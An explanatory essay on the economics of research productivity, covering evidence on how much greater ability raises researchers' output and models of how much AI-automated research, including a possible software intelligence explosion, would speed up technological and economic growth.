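Very able researchers may also make their colleagues more productive, which studies of individual output would miss. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, estimated this effect from the sudden deaths of 112 leading life scientists in the United States. On average, these scientists died at 57, after publishing 139 papers and working with 47 co-authors on American medical school faculties.

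Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died suddenly, the star's co-authors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. They studied sudden deaths because a star's co-authors might be productive only because the star picked promising people, and a sudden death is unrelated to the co-authors' prospects. Collaborations also tend to fade with age, so they matched each co-author with a similar scientist whose star collaborator was still alive.

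A loss of 5% to 8% for each of 47 co-authors adds up to the output of about 2.4 to 3.8 average co-authors, on top of the star's own lost work.

The main difficulty is that co-authors may have lost both a source of ideas and a patron who could introduce them to journal editors or help them win grants. But co-authors suffered more if they worked on topics close to the star's, and not if the star had strong connections to the main funding agency. This suggests that the main loss was the star's ideas.

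The loss to science as a whole may be much smaller. In *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the three economists suggested that another group of scientists might slowly expand to take the star's place. A later study of whole research fields, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star's death, collaborators published less but outsiders published more. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist during their lifetime. Adding up the output lost by a star's colleagues therefore exaggerates the field's loss.

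Azoulay and colleagues chose their stars by grants, citations, patents and prizes, so none of this directly measures ability. A star might owe that record to ability, early luck or a large laboratory.

### Research compared with other work

Robin Hanson's claim that intelligence does not raise productivity vastly more in research than elsewhere requires a comparison between occupations. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, collected data on how much output varies between people who do the same job. They grouped jobs by how much information a worker has to process, and corrected for errors in measuring output and for the fact that employers had already turned away weaker applicants. Leaving out sales jobs, where output varies even more, they found:

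| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation of output, as a share of average output | Output of a good worker divided by that of a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 |
| High | 48% | 2.8 |

(In the last column, a good worker is one standard deviation above average output and a poor one is one standard deviation below.)

Intelligence explains only part of these differences, because effort, experience and other factors also contribute. It seems to explain more of them in complex jobs, since the National Academies' *Cognitive Skills and Job Performance* reports, from many studies, that cognitive skills matter more for productivity there than in simple jobs.

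Suppose that the correlation between ability and output is 0.5 in complex jobs and 0.25 in simple ones (these values are only for illustration). Multiplying each by the standard deviation of output shows what one extra standard deviation of ability is worth:

complex jobs: 0.5 × 48% = 24% more output

simple jobs: 0.25 × 19% = about 5% more output

On these numbers, raising everybody's ability by the same amount would help research about five times as much as it would help routine work. But the high-complexity group also includes many jobs outside research, so a production engineer or a hospital manager might benefit about as much as a scientist. People in these jobs are also the non-researchers most likely to improve technology. Hanson's claim looks reasonable for the comparison that matters most here, between professional researchers and skilled people elsewhere, but it is weaker as a claim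 about all other work.

Output may vary more in research than in most other complex jobs. Azoulay and colleagues note that publications and citations are very unevenly distributed among scientists. If one scientist in a hundred makes half of the important discoveries, the average variation in output across complex jobs will understate the variation in research.

The Finnish data also suggest that intelligence matters more for invention than for medicine or law. By the estimate above, putting everybody in the top tenth for test scores would raise the chance of becoming an inventor by 183% and a doctor by 86%, but would leave the chance of becoming a lawyer unchanged. But these figures are about who enters an occupation, and a doctor's ability could affect her patients a great deal even if it hadn't affected her chance of getting into medical school.

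### Top scorers and basic skills

If a small number of very able people drive progress, countries with many top scorers should grow faster than countries where most people have sound basic skills but few score at the top. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann tested this in "Do better schools lead to more growth?" (2012), using international mathematics and science tests and economic growth from 1960 to 2000 in about 50 countries. On their scale, students in rich countries average 500 points and the standard deviation is 100. They set the threshold for basic skills at 400 points and for top performance at 600.

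Countries where the share of students with basic skills was 10 percentage points higher grew about 0.3 percentage points faster per year. The same difference in the share of top performers was associated with about 1.3 points more growth per year. But countries differ much less in their share of top performers, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 21 for basic skills. A difference of one standard deviation in either share was therefore associated with 0.6 to 0.7 points more growth per year.

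They also found signs that top performers contributed more where more of the population had basic skills. This fits the view that a country needs both people who come up with new ideas and people who can put them to use.

Regressions like these can't easily show causation. They cover only about fifty countries, which also differ in trade, government and history, and several East Asian countries with high scores grew exceptionally fast. Growth can also pay for better schools. Many of the tests took place late in the period, so some scores came after the growth they are supposed to explain. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship.

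Hanushek and Woessmann partly answered the worry about other national differences. Among immigrants to the United States, those educated in high-scoring countries earned more, but those from the same countries who were educated in America did not. This is good evidence that what people learn at school affects their earnings, but it doesn't show how much of a country's growth comes from its best students.

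Even if the growth estimates are right, they are weak evidence about professional researchers, because most countries grow largely by adopting technology from elsewhere, and a top scorer may help with that as an engineer or a manager. The results do make it harder to believe that only a tiny elite matters.

### Beyond the human range

The human evidence might overestimate how much greater ability would raise research output as a whole. Part of an able researcher's success comes from reaching a result before somebody else. If every researcher improved equally, this part of the advantage would disappear. Agarwal and Gaule cite a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran of talented Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991. The newcomers partly displaced American mathematicians, so the total output of American mathematics rose by less than the newcomers produced.

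Able people may also get better equipment and stronger students, which can't go to everybody. Some parts of research, such as following patients for five years in a trial, take the same time however able the researcher is.

The human evidence might also lead to an underestimate of how much ability raises research output, because people are fairly similar in some important ways. For example, nobody can read and remember every published paper and notice when a method from one field solves a problem in another. Comparisons between people include no researcher who can do this, so they can't show what one would achieve.

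The advantage of being first could also be larger for a researcher who is far more able than her rivals. A researcher who is only slightly better than a hundred others will often find that they have already solved the problems within her reach, while one who is far better could start with all the problems that only she can solve. If so, the difference in output between the tenth-best researcher and the best would be a poor guide to how much more someone far more able than the best would produce.

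A single ability score might not describe an AI system well either. People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, but an AI system can be superhuman at one research task and poor at the next, and the tasks it does poorly may limit what it achieves overall.

### Are there diminishing returns to intelligence?

Some people think humans are already close to the point where more intelligence stops helping much. The economist Noah Smith collected several of their arguments on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026.

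François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks of intelligence as how efficiently somebody turns information into useful skill. Efficiency has a maximum. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes less and less difference as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He accepts that individual humans are not quite at the limit, and that machines will be faster and have better memories. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools, such as computers and written records.

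Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their argument on errors that no amount of thought can remove. If chance kept even the best possible forecaster from predicting more than 80% of close elections from the available information, and experts already got 78% right, a vastly more intelligent system could improve on them by only 2 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where computers far outperform people.

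Clifford Sosin, an investor, adds that reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new ones. This matters little in mathematics and programming, because anyone can check an answer without a laboratory. In biology and economics, which involve complex systems, a cleverer scientist would still have to do experiments or wait for events.

These arguments are plausible for some tasks, but it isn't clear how well they apply to research. Researchers choose their problems and can design experiments to reduce their uncertainty, which an election forecaster usually can't. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. That could mean biology is unpredictable, as Sosin would expect, or that a better scientist could have predicted the failures from existing data. Chollet's limit must exist in some form, but nobody knows how far human researchers are from it.

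The limited evidence from people doesn't suggest that the returns to ability are running out. Even among Olympiad participants, who were all exceptional students, higher scorers went on to publish more, and their lead was greatest in the rarest achievements. Smith also reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Human mathematicians had evidently not reached the limit in that field, though Chollet could attribute the result to the model's speed and memory.

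Smith himself is open to the idea of diminishing returns but gives three reasons that AI could still raise productivity a great deal:

- People can build more computers and run more copies of an AI system, whereas they can't quickly increase the number of human researchers.
- AI could learn the many small tricks that factory workers use without being able to explain them. Sensors could record the work, and the system could suggest improvements and test them.
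- Some parts of nature may follow patterns too complicated for a person to understand but regular enough for a computer to use. He calls these "cloud laws".

The first two could be true even if Chollet is right, because they depend on the number of AI systems and how much data they can handle. The second would also help factories even if formal research did not speed up. The third conflicts with Chollet's view, because he expects groups of people with good tools to come close to what AI can do in science. Smith replies that a group can only use patterns that one member can grasp and explain to another. His example is language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple rules and made little progress. AI systems now write fluently, though nobody has found such rules. It is still uncertain whether plasma physics or economics is similar.

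### Converting ability into extra researchers

Forecasters who use an idea production function need to express greater ability as a number. Tom Davidson, who models AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, does this by asking how many additional researchers of ordinary ability would have the same effect.

In his illustration, making researchers one standard deviation more productive has the same effect as tripling their number, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. In Jones's equation, where λ accounts for duplicated work, this means 3^λ = 1.5, so λ is about 0.37.

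Davidson then assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect. For an improvement of n standard deviations:

speed of progress = 1.5^n

equivalent number of researchers = 3^n

The last column of the table shows what would happen with sharply diminishing returns, where the first standard deviation speeds up progress by 50%, the second by 25%, the third by 12.5%, and so on.

| Standard deviations gained | Equivalent number of researchers | Speed of progress with constant returns | Speed of progress with diminishing returns |
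|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 | 729 times | 11 times | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 59,049 times | 58 times | 2.4 times |

The two assumptions give the same result for the first standard deviation and nearly the same result for the second, where most of the human evidence lies. By the tenth, they differ by a factor of more than 20.

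One objection is that no number of average physicists could have done Einstein's work, and Davidson agrees that this may be true. He uses the equivalent researchers only as an accounting device, and his result depends only on his having the first step right and on later steps multiplying progress by the same factor. His model also assumes that adding researchers keeps helping however many there are, which would be absurd for 59,049 times as many actual people. He hopes that this error roughly cancels the error of assuming that enough average researchers could match a genius.

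The first step is uncertain too. Hunter and colleagues' figure of 48% for complex jobs compares one worker's output with another's, so it is weaker support for a factor of 1.5 than it appears. If a researcher who gets 48% more done is equivalent to 1.48 ordinary researchers, duplication reduces the gain, and with a λ of 0.37 progress speeds up by only about 16%. The factor of 1.5 is right only if abler researchers find things that the others would have missed. The Olympiad results give some reason to think they do, since points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later success.

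To apply the method to AI, Davidson also estimates how quickly AI systems become more able. His central assumption is that research gets four times as fast with each tenfold increase in the effective computing power used to train the systems. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as extra computing power. He checked this assumption against a survey in which researchers at AI companies estimated the value of better colleagues. Their answers implied that a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would make progress about 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. He combined this with a separate estimate of how much computing power it takes to get from the median level to the top level, and found that research would get only 2.2 times as fast with each tenfold increase. After two tenfold increases, research would be 16 times as fast on his central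 assumption and about 5 times as fast on the survey-based one.

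## How much smarter researchers would speed up progress

Comparisons of ability help to estimate the researcher speed-up, m. The effect of a given m on technology as a whole depends on the research share, s, and on how researchers' work combines with everybody else's. Growth accounting gives an s of very roughly half for the United States.

### Adding, multiplying or limiting

Suppose a solar company has a laboratory that designs better cells and a factory that keeps finding ways to waste less silicon. Each accounts for half of the company's progress, so s is 0.5. The laboratory becomes ten times as productive, while the factory keeps improving at the same rate as before.

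If the laboratory and the factory work on separate problems, their contributions add up:

speed-up = (1 − s) + s × m

The factory still contributes half the old rate of progress and the laboratory now contributes five times the old rate, so the company improves 5.5 times as fast as before.

If each makes the other's work more useful, the contributions multiply:

speed-up = m^s

This gives 10^0.5, or 3.2. Each doubling of research makes progress about 41% faster, however much research the company already does.

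If the factory must learn to make each new cell before the company gains from it, and can't learn much more without new cells, then each side limits the other:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

The same arithmetic applies to a two-hour journey with an hour on a train and an hour on foot. If the train went ten times as fast, the whole journey would take 66 minutes, which is only 1.8 times as fast as before.

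The table shows the speed-up in technology as a whole when researchers get ten times as much done:

| How the contributions combine | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 2.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
| They multiply | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Each limits the other | 1.2 | 1.8 | 10 |

The forecast therefore depends on how the contributions of researchers and the wider population combine, as well as on the researchers' share. Someone who thinks researchers produce only a fifth of progress, but that the two groups' contributions add, should expect a bigger speed-up (2.8 times) than someone who thinks researchers produce half but that each group limits the other (1.8 times).

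Growth accounts can't show which row is right, because the rows barely differ for small changes. If s is 0.5 and researchers get 10% more done, progress speeds up by 5.0% when contributions add and by 4.8% when each side limits the other. Research budgets usually change by similar amounts from year to year.

The rows diverge because the effect of further research changes as research increases. At the start, 1% more research speeds up progress by 0.5% in all three cases. After the tenfold increase, another 1% speeds it up by 0.9% if contributions add, 0.5% if they multiply, and only 0.09% if each side limits the other.

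### The general formula and its ceiling

All three cases belong to one formula. It uses the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another:

speed-up = ((1 − s) + s × m^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The contributions add when σ is infinite and ρ is 1. They multiply when σ is 1 and ρ is 0, in which case the formula approaches m^s. In the case where each contribution limits the other, σ is 0.5 and ρ is −1.

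Whenever σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so m^ρ shrinks towards zero as m grows. What remains is a ceiling that no amount of research can exceed:

ceiling = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling if s = 0.2 | Ceiling if s = 0.5 | Ceiling if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 5 | 43 |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 1 or more | none | none | none |

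For a research share of one half, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.83 raises the ceiling from 2 to 32. But progress can stay far below a high ceiling even after a large increase in research. At an elasticity of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in what researchers get done would speed up progress only about tenfold, whereas at 0.5, a tenfold increase already brings progress most of the way to its lower ceiling.

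### What is known about the elasticity

Most available estimates concern labour and capital, not researchers and the wider population. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay about whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research, gives a range equivalent to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, but doesn't name most of the studies behind it. One study it names, by Oberfield and Raval, found an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If this range applied to researchers and the wider population, and s were 0.5, the ceiling could be from 1.8 to about 100.

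The essay gives several reasons to distrust such numbers even for AI research, and most of them apply here too:

- Most studies look at short periods. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers, they get in each other's way at first, but managers eventually reorganise the work to use them. Over the long run the elasticity between labour and capital seems to be closer to 1.
- The ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the data, while forecasters want to know what happens when one input grows a thousandfold.
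- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

In an early draft quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford report that the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper. The falling share suggests that the elasticity of substitution between computers and everything else is below 1.

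A similar test for research would be whether extra research became less valuable as research grew faster than other work. Professional researchers' share of patents rose as their numbers did. Patent counts show who invented things but don't measure how much progress would have slowed with less research, so this rise isn't good evidence that the contributions of research and other work add together, even though it at first seems to fit that pattern better.

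The elasticity probably also differs between a single product and the whole economy. Within one product, researchers and factories often need each other. DuPont's plant engineers, for example, needed earlier major inventions to refine. Across industries they depend on each other less, because a new drug can help patients whether or not machinists get better at drilling. An elasticity near 1, where contributions multiply, is a reasonable middle guess, but the evidence is too weak to rule out the other two rows of the first table.

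The ceiling also depends on the starting point. A commenter on the essay imagined a world with the same computers but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. If that researcher assumed equal shares and a typical elasticity, he would conclude that unlimited researchers could make AI progress only a few times faster, although today's AI companies progress far faster than that relative to him. He would be wrong to use a share of a half, because when researchers are that scarce, almost all the gain comes from adding more of them, so s is close to 1 and the ceiling is far higher.

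### More researchers, faster researchers and smarter researchers

The formulas take m as given, but it matters whether the extra research comes from more researchers, faster ones or more capable ones. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days of work, including a chain of 100 one-day steps, each depending on the result of the one before.

- Number: ten researchers could finish in 100 days at best. Ten thousand researchers would also need 100 days.
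- Speed: if the ten researchers thought ten times as fast, they could finish in 10 days. If 60 of the 100 steps consisted of waiting for a coating to age, they would need 64.
- Ability: smarter researchers might see a route with only 50 steps, or realise that the project was not worth doing.

In Jones's equation, with the λ of 0.37 implied by Tom Davidson's illustration, ten times as many researchers get only 2.3 times as much done because they duplicate some of each other's work. But the equation has no upper limit, and a million times as many researchers would get more than 160 times as much done.

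Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them, and probably repeat this several times.

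He adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever helps people divide up research, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. A simulator that lets engineers test a thousand factory layouts at once would count, as would software that coordinates a team of AI systems. In his model:

effective research = whichever is smaller: the research effort available, or the effort that people can coordinate with current technology

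Better technology can raise this limit, so it isn't permanent. What happens when AI systems take over research and multiply depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the limit makes no difference and the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress can still accelerate without end, but it takes longer.
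- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, progress settles at a higher rate and stops accelerating.

We can learn little from past growth about which of these to expect. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so the other has rarely shown up in the data. He says hardly anyone has studied it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI systems the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more systems stops helping and whether better coordination tools change that.

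AI researchers could be easier to coordinate than people because new copies would start with everything the others knew, and they could share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large, one-time increase in the limit. But copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI systems more varied than human teams, though they are much less varied now.

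His limit applies mainly to the number of researchers. Greater ability can still speed up research, and so can faster computer chips, which shorten the steps that have to happen one after another. This is a problem for methods that convert ability into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers. Once a field has as many researchers as it can use, no number of additional ordinary ones would match the effect of making the existing ones smarter. A forecaster who expects AI to provide millions of average researchers should therefore use a much lower m than one who expects the same number of exceptional ones.

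### How the gain changes over time

The speed-ups in the first table apply only at the start, because the gain from a single jump in research fades if ideas get harder to find.

Let X be the initial speed-up from the table, g the growth rate of technology before the jump, t the number of years since, and β the exponent from Jones's equation. If technology would otherwise have kept growing steadily, its lead over that path (as a ratio) follows:

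lead^β = X − (X − 1) × e^(−β × g × t)

speed of progress, compared with before = X / lead^β

The next table uses a β of 3, so each 1% advance makes further growth about 3% harder. It also uses a g of 1% a year and an s of 0.5, and assumes that researchers permanently get ten times as much done as they otherwise would and that the wider population's ideas get harder to find in the same way.

| How the contributions combine | Speed at first | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Eventual lead in technology |
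|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 77% |
| They multiply | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 47% |
| Each limits the other | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 22% |

In all three cases, most of the acceleration disappears within a few decades. Sustaining it would require further increases in m, which might happen if AI systems kept improving or multiplying.

Production experience works in the other direction. When technology improves faster, the economy grows faster, so factories build up experience sooner and the wider population's contribution rises too. Suppose contributions add, s is 0.5 and m is 10, and that half of the wider population's contribution rises in step with total progress while the other half stays fixed. If x is the total speed-up:

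x = 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 + 0.25 × x

Solving this gives an x of 7, instead of 5.5 without the feedback.

The feedback would take time because experience depends on cumulative output, which is everything a factory has ever made. If yearly output had always grown by 3% and then began to grow by 6%, cumulative output would be growing by only 3.9% a year after ten years and 4.9% after twenty-five. The feedback would be faster for new products because they have little past production.

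### Jones and Tonetti's model of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. The model shows how an economy could automate a great deal of work and still accelerate slowly. Output depends on many tasks, all of them essential, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links" because the scarcest ones hold back the total. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

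When either people or machines can do a task, a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper, so it gains nothing at the moment of the switch. It gains afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. For American private business, Jones and Tonetti put the difference at 3.6 percentage points a year. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

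These figures depend on data from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti had list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the difference between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary.

Their formula for a ceiling is the same as the one above, with a different meaning for s. In their version, s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the tasks machines take over. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. They also considered machines that do all cognitive work with infinite productivity, on the assumption that this work makes up a third of the economy:

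(1 / (1 − ⅓))^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19

Output would therefore rise by slightly less than a fifth. Jones later did a similar calculation for half of all inputs and again found a gain of 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That post is on Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's calculation. The formula gives a 19% gain for half the economy when σ is 0.2. The gain would be 35% if σ were 0.3 and 100% if it were 0.5.

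Jones and Tonetti added an idea production function, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, to simulate the future. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, so automation that raises output also funds more research, and the resulting ideas improve the machines. The model has no separate research share, and research never increases tenfold on its own. It is therefore better evidence about broad automation than about what would happen if only researchers became more productive.

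Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of this feedback, which they measure as:

feedback = (λ / β) × (effect of ideas on people + (capital's share of income / labour's share) × effect of ideas on machines)

With their values for private business, the feedback is roughly ⅓ × (0.5 + (0.36/0.64) × 4.13), or about 0.95. Growth explodes only if the feedback is above 1. Below that, growth settles at a steady rate, here 19% a year, though the economy takes an extremely long time to get there. A long-run capital share of income of 38% instead of 36% would be enough to push the feedback above 1.

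They ran two main simulations. In one, automation continues as it has in private business generally. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has been 9.5 percentage points a year. The March paper gives results for both, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, gives newer ones:

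| Simulation | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues: gain in income per person by 2060, compared with steady growth | 13% | 15% |
| Everything improves like computers: yearly growth by 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The slides' graphs don't label the exact years of these points, so the dates in the last column come from the matching graphs in the March paper. Jones and Tonetti had put the gain by 2060 at 19% in the abstract of the January 2026 version.

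In the slow simulation, the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people. In the March paper's fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. No economy could have infinite income, so this result is best read as a sign that the model stops being useful at that point.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, also gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fast simulation and reports that the elasticity is now 0.2. A lower elasticity alone should slow growth, so other changes between the versions must have outweighed it. The projections are sensitive enough that the slow start is more reliable than any particular date or growth rate.

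### If machines also do everybody else's work

So far, the wider population has worked at its old pace or gained only from faster growth. The same machines that speed up research might also run production lines, notice faults and try out small improvements. If they make the wider population w times as productive at improving technology, the formula becomes:

speed-up = ((1 − s) × w^ρ + s × m^ρ)^(1/ρ)

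The next table again sets s at 0.5 and m at 10:

| How the contributions combine | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| They multiply | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Each limits the other | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |

If both groups speed up tenfold, so does technological progress, whatever the research share or the elasticity. If each group limits the other, even doubling the wider population's pace nearly doubles the overall pace. If the wider population's pace stays the same, going from ten times as much research to a hundred times as much would raise the overall pace only from 1.8 to 2.0 times the original pace.

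Bayesian Investor makes much the same argument against Jones and Tonetti. Once machines can do the remaining human tasks, human labour no longer holds back growth, so the important question is when. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be needed for several decades to calm a confused patient at night, rewire an old building or run a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

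This forecast depends mostly on robots. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can now learn about as well as people can, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. He supports this partly by citing AI's rapid improvement on cognitive tasks, but asserts without argument that the pattern extends to physical ones. That is a weak basis for a date as early as 2030. The reasoning about what follows full automation is sound, though, and Jones and Tonetti's own model also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything.

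Growth is harder to predict in an economy where machines do most human work but not all of it. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The speed of automation can therefore matter as much as the number of tasks left to people.

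Some limits would remain even without human labour. Machines can't create more land, and factories would still need energy and raw materials. A coating that takes two months to age would still take two months. But robots might spread practical knowledge much faster than workers. If one robot found a better way to tighten a bolt, its owner could copy the method overnight to every other robot of the same kind, whereas Cornish engineers had to wait for the next monthly report.

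## What the dispute means for AI forecasts

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about which work it will transform first. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research, improve rapidly, and only then speed up other science and the rest of the economy. Others expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs first, and research to accelerate dramatically only later. Forethought, where Tom Davidson works, has modelled the first possibility. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the second in the Epoch AI essay where they attribute about a fifth of American labour productivity growth to research.

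### If AI research goes first

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how quickly AI would improve once a company had fully automated its AI research. In the scenario, the company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as able and think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power stays the same, so all further progress comes from better software, which here means algorithms, training data and anything else that improves an AI system apart from computing power.

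Three inputs largely determine the result:

- Initial speed-up: how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- Returns to research: whether progress then gets faster or slower.
- Distance to the limit: how much better software could ever get. The range is 6 to 16 successive tenfold gains in efficiency.

Software wouldn't improve 900 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need computing power for experiments. One of Forethought's estimates gives research labour and experimental computing equal weight (0.5 each) and sets Jones's λ at 0.6:

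speed-up = 30^(0.6 × 0.5) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The 2.8 comes from having 30 times as many researchers, and the 5.5 comes from having them think 30 times as fast. λ affects only the first number, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anybody's work.

Five AI researchers also estimated, on average, that such a workforce would speed up AI progress about 5 times. Forethought converts this to 10 times for software because it assumes that software has produced half of recent AI progress and extra computing power the other half. When the five considered each source of gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. Forethought chose a median of 8 partly because less capable AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. This discount is sensible, but most of the estimates are still a few people's guesses about a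 situation nobody has experienced.

Forethought expresses the returns to research as r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Better software gives the company proportionately more AI labour, which then improves the software further. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer. The estimate of r goes through several adjustments:

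| Reason for the adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from the history of computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4.0 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
| Researchers get no new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

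The final estimate of r is close to 1, and some of the steps behind it are guesses that change it by a large factor. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and gives a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. In the model, r also falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once software has gone a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress then begins to slow.

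Combining these ranges, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that automated research would compress at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten. Because the model holds computing power fixed, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

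A forecast of rapid progress in AI software can be right even if professional researchers produce only a small part of progress in the economy as a whole. It requires only that research labour can greatly speed up progress in AI software. To extend the forecast to medicine or manufacturing, a forecaster also has to assume that factories, hospitals and users won't hold progress back much.

### If ordinary work goes first

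Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that could automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, even if it were used for nothing else. But they think anyone who had it would gain more by using it for other work. By their figures, 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

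These figures support their conclusion only if AI labour is abundant. If AI made both kinds of work ten times as productive, the gain in ordinary work would raise output about fourfold (10^0.6), and the gain in research by about 30% (10^0.12). But if the first AI workers are expensive and there are only enough to match the existing research workforce, research is the better use of them. Putting them all into research would double research labour and eventually raise output by about 9%. Putting them into ordinary jobs would increase labour by only 5% and output by 3%.

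So while AI labour is scarce, society would gain more from using it for research than for other work. Companies might still use it elsewhere because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of research goes to other firms. This is less of a deterrent for AI companies, which can use improvements to their own systems immediately.

Erdil and Barnett also think that research will be hard to automate. They went through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks, setting standard doses and procedures for drugs, was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Researchers also have to coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course. By the time AI can do all this, they argue, it will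 already be able to do many jobs that are more routine.

AI research is probably easier to automate than medical research. It happens almost entirely on computers, and researchers can often find out quickly whether an idea has worked. Few rules require a human to do it. AI companies know the work well, and they pay their researchers so much that even an expensive replacement could be worth buying. Erdil and Barnett's list is therefore weak evidence about when AI will automate AI research, but better evidence that faster AI research might not quickly speed up medical progress.

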